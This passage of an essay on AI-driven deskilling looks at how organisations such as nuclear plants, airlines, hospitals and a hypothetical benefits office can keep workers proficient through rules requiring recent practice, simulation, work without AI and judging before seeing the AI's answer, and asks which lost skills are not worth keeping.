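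The paper acknowledges most of the protocol's gaps. It has no validation results yet, and nobody has measured whether two analysts would rate the same job alike. For now, the protocol is useful mainly as a list of questions that a firm should answer before it signs a contract. Because the weights are written down, staff can at least argue about them, which is harder when a finance department has left tacit knowledge out.

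### Rules that require recent practice

The nuclear power and aviation industries have paid the longest to maintain skills that people seldom use. Under the American rules that Gan and Gan summarise, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

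The pilots' rule is weaker than the reactor rules. The European long-haul first officers described earlier averaged 2.4 landings a month, so they would have made at least twice as many as the rule requires, yet they flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Landings also give little practice in the mental work that Casner's pilots found hardest, such as keeping track of the route without the computer. The reactor rules cover more of the skills an operator might lose, because they require ordinary shifts, rehearsals of rare events and a test of the result.

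Encouraging people to practise a skill seems to achieve little if no one measures whether they do. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration cited a rise in manual handling errors and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the transport department's inspector general found that the agency had no process for making sure pilots stayed proficient and had limited means of finding out how often they flew by hand.

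These rules make sense, but the evidence for them is indirect. Pilots with more recent practice fly better, but none of the research that Gan and Gan review compared operators who were subject to such a rule with similar operators who weren't. Few other occupations could copy the rules cheaply. Seven shifts a quarter is about 11 per cent of full-time work. If caseworkers spent that much time on claims without the program, and each claim took three times as long, the office would lose about 7 per cent of its output. For the five supervisors in the earlier example, that comes to roughly €20,000 a year. That would be worth paying if it kept their catch rate at 80 per cent instead of 30, but no study has measured whether it would.

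### Simulation and work without AI

Simulators let people practise failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis of medical training in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. This is good evidence that people can learn a defined procedure in a simulator, but weaker evidence that simulators can maintain a broad skill for years. In a benefits office, the simulator could be a folder of old claims with known answers. It would cost little, but last year's claims may not prepare staff well for a flood.

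Regular work without the machine exposes people to the full variety of real cases. Singh and colleagues list several ways institutions arrange this, including workplaces without AI and a minimum number of unaided cases before anyone gets access to it. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. Toyota's manual lines serve a similar purpose.

The nearest thing to a test comes from colonoscopy. The Japanese and Polish doctors both alternated between working with and without AI, but only the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell. If the Polish result is genuine, alternating is not enough by itself to preserve skill. It may matter whether people treat the unaided days as real work or as days when the equipment is missing.

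For beginners, the timing of work without AI probably matters more than the amount. Caosun and Aral recommend that trainees learn the whole job before they use AI, since their model predicts that novices who start with it may never become skilled. The recommendation is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's programming trial, but the model assumes that AI use displaces learning. Training this way also costs employers money, because a new caseworker who spends her first year without AI handles fewer claims and may then leave for a rival employer. Firms are more likely to accept this cost if they share it or if a regulator requires all of them to train this way.

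### Judging first

Asking people to form their own view before seeing the machine's answer is attractive because it turns ordinary work into practice. Caosun and Aral, for example, suggest having junior lawyers draft their own analysis before reading the AI's. They expect this to lower productivity at first but make the result depend more on the lawyer's expertise.

This proposal is untested. Everett's trial used this order with physicians but did not examine how their skill changed over time. The AI maths tutor described earlier provides better evidence that design can protect learning, but its users were pupils, and experienced staff may respond differently. They may also enter a careless first answer if they know the program will correct it.

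An office could reduce both the cost and the carelessness by using the method on a random tenth of claims and recording whether the first answer was right. This would continuously test unaided skill without taking anyone away from real work. The program would still check each claim afterwards, so practice need not mean more mistakes for claimants.

The test needs enough cases to detect a loss of skill. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without can distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90 per cent. That is too few to detect the loss from a single period without practice. Forty caseworkers could do five cases each, which would measure the office's skill with little work per person but give almost no information about any individual's skill.

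Managers also need a reason to act on the result. Caosun and Aral propose tying managers' bonuses or promotion to how well their staff work unaided several years later. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) also find, using a model, that more AI assistance can lower long-run productivity. They recommend remedial training and obstacles that make people put in some effort before they rely on the AI. None of these measures has been tested in a field trial. The obstacles are the riskiest because busy staff are good at getting round them.

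### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some lost skills aren't worth saving. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the United States, remembers worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says in Tanner's article that, fifteen or twenty years later, the technology has improved so much that surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

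The example is one surgeon's recollection, and he speaks of many complications, not all. It still supports the view that losing a skill is not always harmful. Employers once paid people to do long division, and nobody proposes regular practice to preserve that skill. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, hopes that people who know about deskilling will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to hand over.

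Keyhole surgery became safer to rely on because surgeons found ways to fix its complications with the same kind of tools, so they needed open surgery less often when something went wrong. Norsk Hydro's factories had no such substitute when their computers stopped, and some had to call on retired workers. A benefits office could likewise ask what it would do if its program failed. If a second program, a week's delay or a flat payment to everyone would be good enough, it can stop paying for people who calculate entitlements by hand.

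A benefits office may still need people who understand entitlements well enough to see that a figure is wrong. A caseworker can lose the ability to calculate a benefit to the cent and still notice that a cleaner on €900 a month shouldn't be getting the same as a family with no income. But many caseworkers learned what a normal claim looks like by doing the calculations, so an office can give up that skill only if its staff have another way to learn to spot errors.

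While keyhole surgery was improving, hospitals could still call on older surgeons who had learned to operate the traditional way. An organisation that expects a skill to become obsolete can deliberately keep a small group in practice until the new system has dealt with its own failures for several years. This costs far less than training everyone, but the group must have more than one person. The accounting firm that lost track of its clients' tax differences had made one employee responsible for keeping up the team's expertise, and that employee left.
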